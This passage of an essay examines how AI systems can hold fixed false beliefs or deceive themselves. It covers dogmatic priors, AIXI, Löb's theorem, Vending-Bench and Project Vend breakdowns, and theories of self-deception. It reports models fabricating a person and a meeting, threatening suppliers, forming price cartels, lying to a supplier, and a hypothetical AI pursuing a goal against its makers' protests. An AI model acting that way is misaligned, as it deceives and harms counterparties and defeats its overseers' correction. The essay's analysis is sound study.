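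Suppose a reasoner is 90% sure that the Earth is flat and the evidence is genuine. It gives a 9% chance that the Earth is flat and a conspiracy fakes the evidence that it is round, and a 1% chance that the Earth is round. It then sees photographs that are ten times as likely under either of the last two hypotheses as under the first.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After 6 photographs | After 600 photographs |
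|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, evidence genuine | 90% | under 0.001% | almost 0% |
| Flat, evidence staged | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Round | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The reasoner has responded correctly to every photograph and ended up believing in a conspiracy. Its confidence that the Earth is flat has fallen only from 99% to 90%, and more photographs of the same kind will not reduce it further.

Suspicion of this sort is often sensible. Fraud is common, and a caller who claims to be from your bank may sound the same whether he is honest or a fraudster. But you can test your suspicion by hanging up and ringing the number on your card, which a fraudster is unlikely to answer. If you then decide that the fraudsters must have printed the card, and that the police officer who vouches for it works for them too, you can remain suspicious even when you are wrong.

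A careful Bayesian can't make these additions without lowering the probability of the whole story. The vague claim that somebody is faking the evidence does not predict pictures of a globe. If the conspirators could as easily have faked any of ten shapes, the probability of a globe under that claim is only 10%, and the first picture counts against it by ten to one. The claim that somebody is faking evidence of a globe does predict the picture, but it should start with a lower probability because it is more specific. A person who invents the specific version after seeing the picture, and gives it the full probability of the vague one, has made a mistake. But a reasoner that gave the specific version a high probability from the start will stay suspicious without making any mistake in updating.

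Language models have some reason to suspect that they are being tested, since developers do test them in artificial settings, but at least one model has mistaken real systems for a simulation. A model that can't tell the difference can still make good decisions. Suppose a pilot is 99% sure that he is in a flight simulator, and a real crash would be 1,000 times as bad as the extra effort of flying carefully. If careless flying would certainly cause a crash, its expected harm is ten times as bad as that effort, so he should fly carefully. If he thought the chance that the flight was real was less than one in a thousand, the same calculation would favor flying carelessly.

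### Never looking

In these examples, the reasoner at least receives the evidence. An agent that chooses its own actions can also unintentionally act in ways that keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose an agent must pick between two options every round. Option A reliably pays 0.5. The agent gives a 90% probability to B being ruinous, meaning that a single try would reduce all its future pay to zero, and 10% to B paying 1 a round. The expected pay from B is then

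0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a round

This is less than 0.5, so the agent picks A. The reward from A is equally likely whatever B is like, so the agent learns nothing about B and faces the same choice in the next round. If B is in fact harmless, the agent loses half a point every round forever, while remaining 90% sure that B would ruin it.

The permanence of the ruin is crucial. If a bad result from B lost the agent only that round's points, the agent would lose 0.4 points on average by trying B once. It would also have a 10% chance of gaining half a point in every later round, which averages 0.05 points a round. These gains would make up for the loss after eight more rounds, so an agent with a long future should try B.

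This agent is ignorant rather than deluded, because it isn't overlooking any evidence against its belief. Its own sensible choices keep it ignorant. Most of us would say that someone who refuses to taste unfamiliar mushrooms is showing good judgement, though they may be in the same position.

### Even an ideal agent can be dogmatic

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that something similar can happen to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer could run AIXI exactly. It gives a probability above zero to, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could describe. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Environments with shorter programs usually start with higher probabilities, but a program's length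 depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of AIXI with different priors.

AIXI assigns every computable environment a prior probability above zero, so it does not rule out the true environment if that environment is computable. One might hope that enough experience would correct any prior that does not rule out the truth.

Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. They prove that for any computable policy, however foolish, and any small number ε, some permitted prior will make AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than ε.

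The proof works by constructing an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but pays nothing for ever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ν is the environment with the hell in it and ξ is the original mixture of environments. The weights do not add up to 1, which the theory allows. If ε is 0.01, the hell environment has about 99% of the total weight. A departure from the policy is then worth less than 0.01, because even if the original mixture promises a perfect reward of 1, it has only about 1% of the weight. The agent therefore does better by obeying, as long as obedience is worth more than 0.01. While it obeys, both parts of the prior predict exactly the same observations, so the 99% never changes.

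The hell environment combines the two previous problems, because it fits everything the agent sees and deters the agent from the one experiment that would distinguish it from the original mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof in which every environment has a twin that is identical except that departing from the policy leads to hell. Each twin is assigned a much higher prior probability than the environment it copies.

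Suppose an agent earns one point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third digit right. The policy averages a third of a point per digit, which is well above 0.01, so a dogmatic AIXI would stick to it and do worse than someone tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward does succeed at this task, because a threat about the distant future doesn't affect its choices.

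AIXI still learns to predict the parts of the world it sees, and its estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges on the truth. But it may stay wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. This is fairly close to the brilliant physicist with one false belief, although the theorem most naturally explains how false beliefs about untried actions can persist, and the physicist's false belief is about the shape of the Earth.

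A system that only predicts is safer. If it predicts a computable sequence of digits, changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI, because its predictions affect its actions, which affect what it sees. But they also mention that the Bayesian agent eventually does as well as possible if its environment always lets it recover and its planning horizon grows without limit. Similarly, option B was worth trying when the damage lasted only one round.

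Maximising expected reward does not make an agent "ideal" in most of the ways we care about. Leike and Hutter prove that some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard formal measure of intelligence. That measure also depends on a prior, and with a different one, doing nothing would be nearly the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind their bad priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into a familiar one would not solve this, because someone would still have to choose the familiar language.

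Making the agent explore can correct some false beliefs, but others can be corrected only by taking a risk that would be foolish if they were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example with two options, the agent would have a 10% chance of trying B at each draw. It would soon find out if B were harmless, but if B were ruinous, it would have about a 90% chance of ruining itself within 22 draws. Leike and Hutter similarly object that another exploring agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

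### Can a reasoner check itself?

A reasoner worried that it was in one of these positions might examine its own methods. Yudkowsky points out that it would have to use those same methods, since it has no others. He thinks the examination can still be worthwhile. People who give up a religion usually begin to doubt it while they still believe, for example when they notice that their prayers go unanswered. But a method's endorsement of itself is worthless on its own. If you write on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true, and then that a helium atom weighs 20 grams, the first sentence gives you no reason to believe the second.

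Mathematicians can make part of this problem exact by considering a machine that reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe its own proofs. We would like the machine to establish that whatever it proves is true. For each statement *P*, it would need to prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true."

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do this only for statements that it can already prove:

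if PA ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then PA ⊢ *P*

Here PA is Peano arithmetic, ⊢ means "proves", and □*P* is the statement that PA proves *P*. In Inference (2021), the philosopher Graham Priest explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are true, everything they prove is true. Every statement of the form □*P* → *P* is then true as well, but the machine can't prove most of them.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

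1. Suppose PA proves that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
2. Construct a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true." Kurt Gödel's methods make this possible.
3. Suppose *L* is provable. PA can check proofs, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L*, it can prove *P*. By the first assumption, *P* is then true.
4. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if *L* is provable, then *P* is true. But that is just *L*, so PA has now proved *L*.
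5. Since *L* is provable, PA can prove *P*.

If *P* is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency must also prove a contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

This doesn't mean the machine's reasoning is faulty. A proof of its own soundness wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is sound. But the theorem is a problem for a machine that insists on proof before it trusts anyone. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a result by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that such a machine can fully trust only agents with strictly weaker systems of reasoning than its own. It therefore can't fully trust even its future self.

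One way around the obstacle is to settle for degrees of confidence. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Levine compares these probabilities to share prices. The defining condition is that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that such a reasoner does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. According to the reference page *Löb's theorem*, researchers came to see the obstacle as much less important after this work.

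However, the guarantees apply in the long run, and nothing limits how long that is, so a logical inductor could be badly wrong about a subject for a million years and still satisfy the definition. Even in the long run, it is certain to lose its predictable biases only on questions where it learns the earlier answers before guessing the next one, or where the share of true answers approaches a fixed value.

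### The troll under the bridge

The Troll Bridge puzzle shows how an agent can go wrong by checking its own reasoning. The researcher Abram Demski has written about it, drawing on results by Sam Eisenstat. In the puzzle, an agent wants to cross a bridge. It gets 10 points for crossing safely and 0 for wading through the stream. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. In the simplest version, a bad reason means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

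The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic. It looks for proofs that a given action leads to a given score, and takes the action with the highest score it has proved. It also knows its own program, so it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I cross, even though I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. My program would let me cross only if I had also proved that crossing leads to a better score.
3. I would then have proved two different scores for the same action, so my logic would be inconsistent.
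4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and I would get −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing really does lead to −10.

The last line has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the agent can prove outright that crossing leads to −10, and it wades through the stream instead. If its logic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe Peano arithmetic to be, the troll would have left the bridge intact.

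In formal logic, "if I cross, I get −10" is true whenever the agent does not cross, so in that sense the agent has proved nothing false. Its mistake is to use the statement to predict what would happen if it did cross.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. He doesn't object to its caution, since an agent that needs proof can't be sure that its logic is consistent. To show the difference, he describes an agent that weighs probabilities but assigns zero probability to anything its logic refutes. This agent should accept a small risk for a large reward. But the same argument makes it certain of the explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point.

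Experience may not help either. Demski says that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely many times, earning 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and stops. He does not give the full derivation. If he is right, the agent would abandon a well-supported belief because of a valid argument. A simpler learner that never reasons about its own logic could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

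Some people find the agent's reasoning sane, because if crossing would show that it is irrational, and irrational agents get blown up, it seems right to stay off the bridge. Demski replies with a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting his queen in danger. He reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so he plays something else. He should have worked out where the move led before deciding what kind of player would make it. The reply is persuasive for chess, though Demski accepts that it does not show how to repair the agent at the bridge. He also accepts that such situations are rare, and uses the puzzle mainly to test theories of how an agent should think about actions it will not take.

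### Whether real systems start like this

One objection is that practical systems do not have priors like these, which Leike and Hutter designed to cause failures. A language model gets its initial beliefs from a large amount of text that it did not choose, so it sees plenty of evidence about the Earth even if it would not have looked for it.

This objection is fairly strong in the case of the flat Earth. To keep believing in it despite all the evidence it would meet while doing physics, a machine would need something like a zero prior or a firm belief in a conspiracy. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce either by accident.

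But milder versions of these problems don't require a strange prior. The agent with two options stayed ignorant because it thought permanent ruin more likely than not, and it would have behaved the same way whether it put the chance of ruin at 60% or 90%. Leike and Hutter note that their result applies to Bayesian agents in general if the prior can take any form. Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning without any explicit prior. If early penalties make a system very unlikely to take an action, it may not discover that the action has become safe.

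Zero priors are also common in ordinary software, because programmers often write programs that treat something as given. Levine imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a highway as its destination. If the drone's program treats the map as certain, camera images of traffic will not make it change course, and it will put the pizza down on the road.

Developers might even create a dogmatic prior on purpose. The "Simulation Theology" proposed for machines closely resembles the hell Leike and Hutter describe. A machine that always obeyed because it feared permanent punishment would never learn from experience whether disobedience is punished. It might still find other evidence against the belief, for instance by reading about how its developers trained it.

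## What "insane" could mean for a machine

A machine that obeys forever because it expects hell if it doesn't may seem insane, even if its reasoning contains no mistake. People use "insane" for three different conditions. A man who is convinced that he is dead has a delusion. A patient with a high fever who loses track of the conversation and starts talking to the curtains can no longer think in an orderly way, but may have no fixed false belief. Someone who gives up a career to count the blades of grass in city parks has a goal that most of us find mad, though he may count them accurately.

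The difference affects whether a deranged machine would be too confused to do much harm. A machine in breakdown might well be, because it would struggle to carry out a long plan. This is much less likely for a machine with a strange goal, because sound reasoning can serve a strange goal as well as any other. A deluded machine would fail mainly at plans that depend on its false belief.

### Delusion without illness

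*Self-Deception, Delusion and the Boundaries of Folk Psychology* (Bortolotti and Mameli, 2012) draws on the American psychiatric manual DSM-IV to describe a delusion as a belief that someone holds with conviction and rarely questions or revises. Such beliefs are typically implausible and poorly supported by evidence. Clinical delusions are also symptoms of disorders such as schizophrenia and dementia, and tend to disrupt everyday life. In one of the paper's examples, a stroke had paralysed a woman's left arm, but as the arm lay still, she said it was pointing at her doctor's nose.

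Conviction and resistance to evidence apply to machines fairly easily, since researchers can measure how confident a model is in a claim and how far contrary evidence shifts it. Distress doesn't obviously apply, but human delusions don't require it either. Delusions of grandeur, for example, can raise a person's self-esteem.

The idea of illness is harder to apply to a machine, because it implies a healthy state that the patient has left. If researchers train a model to believe that the Earth is flat, the model is working as they intended and nothing in it is broken. Disrupted functioning partly applies, because a machine can fail at its tasks. But the flat-Earth physicist does nearly all of its work well, so a definition that required disruption might exclude the case we most want to understand.

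DSM-IV also makes an exception for beliefs that are normal in a person's culture. A language model's closest equivalent to a culture is its training text, which includes writing by both flat-Earthers and astronomers, so it is unclear which beliefs the exception would cover.

The definition for a machine therefore keeps only the requirement of a fixed false belief that resists evidence the holder has and could use. A system with a dogmatic prior could count as deluded on this definition, even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

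### A network with symptoms

Researchers have tried to produce something like a delusion by altering a neural network. In *Using Computational Patients to Evaluate Illness Mechanisms in Schizophrenia* (2011), Ralph Hoffman, Uli Grasemann, Risto Miikkulainen and colleagues worked with DISCERN, a network that learns and retells stories. They taught it autobiographical stories and crime stories, then altered it in eight ways, each representing a theory of what goes wrong in schizophrenia, such as disrupted working memory.

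For comparison, 20 healthy people and 37 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder listened to stories and retold them after a delay. All eight alterations could match the healthy people's errors equally well. The patients' errors best matched an alteration called hyperlearning, in which the network reacted too strongly to its own prediction errors while storing the stories. The altered network also consistently confused characters from the autobiographical stories with characters from the crime stories, much as a patient might come to believe he was involved in a crime he had only heard about.

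So a network can produce something that looks like a delusion because one part of its learning is too strong, without wanting the false story to be true. But DISCERN probably did not believe its false stories, since it did little besides retell stories and had no other tasks in which to rely on them. The result also does not establish the cause of schizophrenia, because patients' brains could produce the same errors on this task through a different mechanism.

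### Collapse in a simulated shop

Language models have broken down without anyone altering them to cause it. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), they asked models to run a simulated vending machine. In each run, the model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It emailed suppliers, set prices and sent a helper program to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

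The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in one of its runs.

The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock them, though they could still come later in the day. The helper reported an error. A person would probably have waited a few hours and tried again.

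In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided after such errors that the business was about to fail and announced its closure. It reported a cybercrime to the FBI when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. When the program repeatedly prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead, and later that the business's existence was metaphysically impossible.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second, and eventually demanded over $30,000 for an order worth $272.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing that it would use its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

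Haiku's false belief about the supplier lasted for months of simulated time, but Haiku had not looked at the evidence against it. It resembles the agent that never tries option B, except that Haiku could have checked the stock again with almost no effort.

Sonnet's belief is closer to a delusion. The continuing fee was evidence that the business was still open, but the agent explained it as theft. According to Bortolotti and Mameli, some human delusions are hypotheses that people adopt to make sense of unusual and powerful experiences. A machine could presumably adopt such a hypothesis to explain an error message it doesn't understand.

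Lost context is another possible explanation, since an agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. But Backlund and Petersson found little relation between the day a model's context window filled up and the day it stopped selling (a correlation of 0.17). On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Full windows are therefore unlikely to explain the collapses in general, though one crucial email could still have dropped out of an agent's window.

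Role-play probably explains much of the style. Once an agent's history contains closure notices and a report to the FBI, another grim announcement is a likely continuation. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business and later began to write about itself in the third person, as a despairing character in a short story. In the story, the agent noticed the date on an old email and wondered whether the goods had arrived after all. The model then restocked the vending machine and made some sales, so the role-play seems to have helped it recover.

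### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a similar experiment with a real shop. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. On the afternoon of 31 March, it mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods to customers while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

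Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes later recorded a meeting with the team that never took place, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but role-play seems likely to have contributed. The instructions told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and had a name, an email address and a home office, and nearly all the shopkeepers in its training text have bodies. Its mention of the Simpsons' address also suggests it was drawing on fiction. Lost context may have contributed too, because the shop's full history did not fit in the model's context window and Claudius depended on its notes.

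Claudius claimed to be human for about a day, which is short for a fixed belief. Its recovery is not very reassuring, though, because it does not seem to have simply accepted the staff's correction. It returned to normal only after inventing a second false story that explained the first.

Anthropic later moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December follow-up, reports that the shop traded much better. However, Claudius and a second agent that acted as its chief executive sometimes messaged each other all night, and their business updates turned into declarations of "eternal transcendence". The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so neither was likely to interrupt the other. Firmer instructions eventually solved the problem. Those instructions gave the agents no evidence about transcendence, so the declarations look more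 like a conversational habit than a belief.

### Models that dispute the date

A language model has no clock. If nobody tells it the date, it may reasonably guess one close to the end of its training data. In odder cases, a model rejects a correction.

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where he could see the second *Avatar* film, which had come out the previous December. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet. It correctly gave the date as February 2023 but treated December 2022 as still in the future. When the user objected, it insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that his phone was faulty, and asked him to apologise. The correct date was already in the conversation, so the chatbot failed to use evidence it had. The failure lasted for only one conversation, though, and another user could have got the right answer.

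In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported a dispute with Google's Gemini 3, which kept denying that it was 2025. When he showed it news articles and pictures, it responded that he had faked them. Karpathy then realised he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and apologised.

Gemini's suspicion was wrong but not crazy. Users do try to trick language models, and a user who was lying about the date could have supplied fake articles. Gemini changed its mind as soon as the search tool gave it evidence from a source the user did not control, so it was not deluded about the date.

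### Do psychiatric labels help?

In *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), Nell Watson and Ali Hessami propose a catalogue of 32 machine disorders, modelled on psychiatric manuals. The disorders range from confidently fabricating information to replacing human values with the system's own. Watson and Hessami also suggest treatments inspired by psychotherapy. They present the psychiatric language as an analogy and do not claim that machines suffer from mental illness.

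A shared list of this kind could help people report strange behaviour consistently. Some of the disorders already have familiar technical names, but an engineer who sees a rarer one for the first time may find it useful to know that others have seen it too.

The objection is that a diagnosis seems to explain more than it does. In Vending-Bench, one model wrote to the FBI, another stopped using its tools correctly, and a third produced despairing text. Backlund and Petersson traced most such failures to the same misunderstanding about deliveries, but a psychiatrist might diagnose three disorders. One label would also cover problems that need different remedies. A model may claim to be human because it is playing a character, because a false note has misled it, or because researchers trained it to believe this.

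Psychiatric labels can be misleading for humans too, since doctors diagnose many disorders by their symptoms without knowing the cause. With a machine, however, researchers can often rerun the episode with one thing changed. For example, they could remove the false note and see whether the model still claims to be human, and they would learn more from that than from choosing the right label.

### Fewer collapses, more misconduct

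The Vending-Bench collapses involved models that are now old, and newer ones seem much steadier. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the best models no longer struggle with coherence on the test. Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 on a harder version, beating the previous record of $5,478. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 earned. The published score is also an average of five runs, which could miss a collapse that happens once in a hundred runs.

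Newer models still make stranger mistakes than you would expect from their scores. Andon Labs also put GPT-5.5 in charge of a real café in Stockholm. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the company's experiments, co-founder Petersson (2026) says that when staff asked the model to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were ideal because the café made no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time. Many human managers could make this mistake, and few people would call them insane for it.

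The company now worries more about how the models make their money. According to Petersson, some agents formed price cartels, and one falsely told a supplier that a rival had offered a lower price. Anthropic's Fable model considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and so could not be harmed. Its belief about the customer was true, and it might have treated a real customer fairly, so the case is hard to interpret.

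Newer models have not always behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of the deception the company had found in those models, but also earned less. Later models were less scrupulous. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

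An agent that proposes a cartel and then undercuts it may be troubling because of its goals and what it is willing to do to achieve them, but it is not confused.

### Goals that seem mad

In a well-known thought experiment, programmers tell an extremely capable AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that no such AI could exist. If a person seriously proposed this plan, he says, most of us would question that person's sanity, so it is odd to attribute it to a superintelligence. His argument goes roughly as follows:

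1. A capable AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. Suppose it concludes that the drip is the best way to make people happy, and its programmers protest that they never meant this.
3. The protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. If it carries on regardless, it is treating its conclusion as infallible.
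4. It would then know that it is fallible while acting as if it were not. Loosemore thinks a coherent, intelligent system could not tolerate such a contradiction.
5. The AI would therefore notice the fault and redesign itself to take more of the context into account, with a secure place for the code that checks its plans against the programmers' intentions.

Loosemore blames the picture of AI as a logical engine that derives conclusions from explicit statements and never reconsiders them. He expects the repaired machine to work more like a brain, with many small elements adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. He points out that about seven billion minds of this kind already existed, while nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

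The usual reply distinguishes knowing what the programmers meant, which is a belief, from caring about it, which is a goal. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online response to Loosemore, explains that the AI Yudkowsky has in mind would listen to its makers' protests and understand that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

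A small calculation shows why this involves no contradiction. Suppose the AI's goal awards 100 points for a drugged population and 60 for an ordinary one. Let *q* be the probability, according to the AI, that its makers meant something else. Then

expected utility of the drip = *q* × 100 + (1 − *q*) × 100 = 100

The value of *q* makes no difference, so the AI chooses the drip even if it is certain that its makers meant something else. If its goal instead awards the 100 points only if the makers really meant the drip, the drip's expected utility is (1 − *q*) × 100. When *q* is 99%, this is only 1 point, and the AI leaves people alone. The same belief about the makers leads to opposite actions under the two goals.

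Humans often behave like the first AI. A tax lawyer may know that parliament did not intend a loophole and still use it. We may disapprove, but we don't think the lawyer has contradicted himself.

This also undermines Loosemore's claim about self-repair. The AI would judge any proposed redesign by its current goal, and by that standard a version that refused to drug people would be worse. The AI might know exactly how to write a better goal, but its programmers needed that knowledge before they switched it on.

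Loosemore's argument is much stronger if the AI receives its goal as an English sentence and uses its general knowledge to interpret it. Reading "make people happy" as a request for dopamine drips would then be an ordinary misunderstanding, which a good reasoner should correct. Language models receive many of their instructions this way and are good at working out what people mean. Critics of the reply also argue that it assumes a hand-written goal kept separate from the rest of the system's knowledge, which describes a trained network poorly. The reply shows that a brilliant machine could coherently pursue a mad goal, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

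However, even if a model understands what its makers meant by an instruction, it still needs a reason to follow it, and only training can provide one. Petersson describes a small test of this. After a listener asked a radio station run by Gemini to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it, Andon Labs copied the station's history and repeated the request 25 times for each of several models. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song about half the time, sometimes after writing that the song's history called for care. These replies suggest that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it. Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

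## Self-deception and the parts it needs

Claudius, the shopkeeping model, claimed to be human and stopped only after inventing a second false story to explain the first. This looks a little like a person saving face. Whether a machine could really deceive itself depends on what self-deception is, which philosophers find puzzling even in people.

A liar usually knows the truth and tries to make someone else believe the opposite. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, explains that applying this picture to a single person creates two puzzles. The static puzzle is how she could believe, as the deceiver, that a claim is false and at the same time believe, as the victim, that it is true. The dynamic puzzle is how she could come to be deceived. People lie on purpose, so she would need a plan to fool herself, and that plan should fail if she knows about it. Some theorists accept the comparison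 with lying and conclude that self-deception is impossible.

### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson kept much of the comparison but proposed that the mind is divided. Bortolotti and Mameli illustrate his view with Sylvia, who failed her driving test. She has good evidence that she drove badly, but she believes she failed because the examiner was prejudiced against women. On Davidson's account, she also believes that she drove badly. She can hold both beliefs because they are in separate parts of her mind, so she never notices the contradiction. Davidson thought that a self-deceiver must be aware that the evidence is against her belief, since otherwise she would have no reason to avoid it.

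The division also fits Davidson's view that a creature must be mostly rational to have beliefs at all. Each part of Sylvia's mind can be fairly consistent, and the irrationality lies in how the parts affect each other.

In *Pseudorationality*, Piper gives a different reason why a contradiction might stay hidden. She argues that we can make sense of our experience at any moment only by regarding everything in it as consistent. If we hold contradictory beliefs, we can't see the contradiction, so she concludes that self-deception is as inevitable as self-consciousness. Her claim seems too strong, because people sometimes catch themselves in a contradiction, though perhaps they give up one of the beliefs as they notice it.

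The static puzzle is less troubling in the case of a machine. A database can record in one file that a shop is open and in another that it has closed, and the contradiction has no effect until a program compares the two. Language models also give incompatible answers in separate chats. But isolated records and answers are not yet beliefs, if a belief is something the system relies on across many tasks. A machine version of Davidson's Sylvia would rely on a claim in one wide range of tasks and on its denial in another, and something would keep the two apart.

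### Mele's biased thinker

Mele rejects the comparison between self-deception and lying. He once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but he was wrong. So a person can cause a false belief without knowing the truth or meaning to deceive anyone, and Mele thinks people usually deceive themselves this way.

On his account, Sylvia never comes to believe that she drove badly. She wants to be a good driver, and this affects how she handles the evidence. Perhaps she skims the examiner's list of mistakes and thinks for a long time about a remark he made that sounded sexist. To her, it feels like thinking the matter over. Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive herself into a belief:

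1. The belief is false.
2. She treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives have biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better.

He doesn't think the last condition is always necessary, because someone can also deceive herself by taking care not to collect the evidence.

Mele cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When Kunda made the danger sound modest, the women who consumed a lot were no less convinced than the other women. The threatened women presumably did not plan to mislead themselves. They may have looked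 harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully.

Davidson would ask why anyone would treat evidence unfairly without first seeing that it was strong and unwelcome. Mele replies that many biases don't require this awareness. People tend to give vivid examples too much weight and to look for evidence that confirms a hypothesis, even when they don't care whether the hypothesis is true. A wish can strengthen these habits, for instance by making welcome evidence more vivid.

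Another objection is that people deceive themselves selectively, as if they were choosing when to do it. Mele imagines an academic, Don, who wants to believe that his paper is finished but spends another week looking for problems. When a journal rejects the paper, he wants just as much to believe that the journal was wrong, and he convinces himself that it was. Mele suggests that Don strongly wants to avoid submitting a paper that isn't ready, and cares much less about avoiding a mistake over the rejection. This would explain the difference without supposing that Don secretly decided to deceive himself about the rejection.

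Psychologists have looked for people who hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own. Some people denied that a voice was theirs while showing the bodily reactions that usually accompany recognising it. Mele points out that a bodily reaction is not necessarily a belief, and that another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

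George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, and then do it again. Before the second attempt, they told some people that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others the opposite. People's tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to change it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they had tried but were unaware of the belief. Mele thinks they could have been trying without believing it at any level, just as someone might study law to win her parents' love without ever realising that this was her reason.

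Mele's account seems better supported, because it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. It also fits Robert Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, since liars with a hidden belief in the truth might still give themselves away by sweating. Mele claims only that nobody has produced a case that requires a divided mind, not that divided minds are impossible.

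He also accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose, if they are forgetful enough. His example is Ike, a prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that this is false and expecting to forget. Weeks later, Ike has forgotten the plan, so he believes the entry when he reads it.

### Lies, wishes and mistakes

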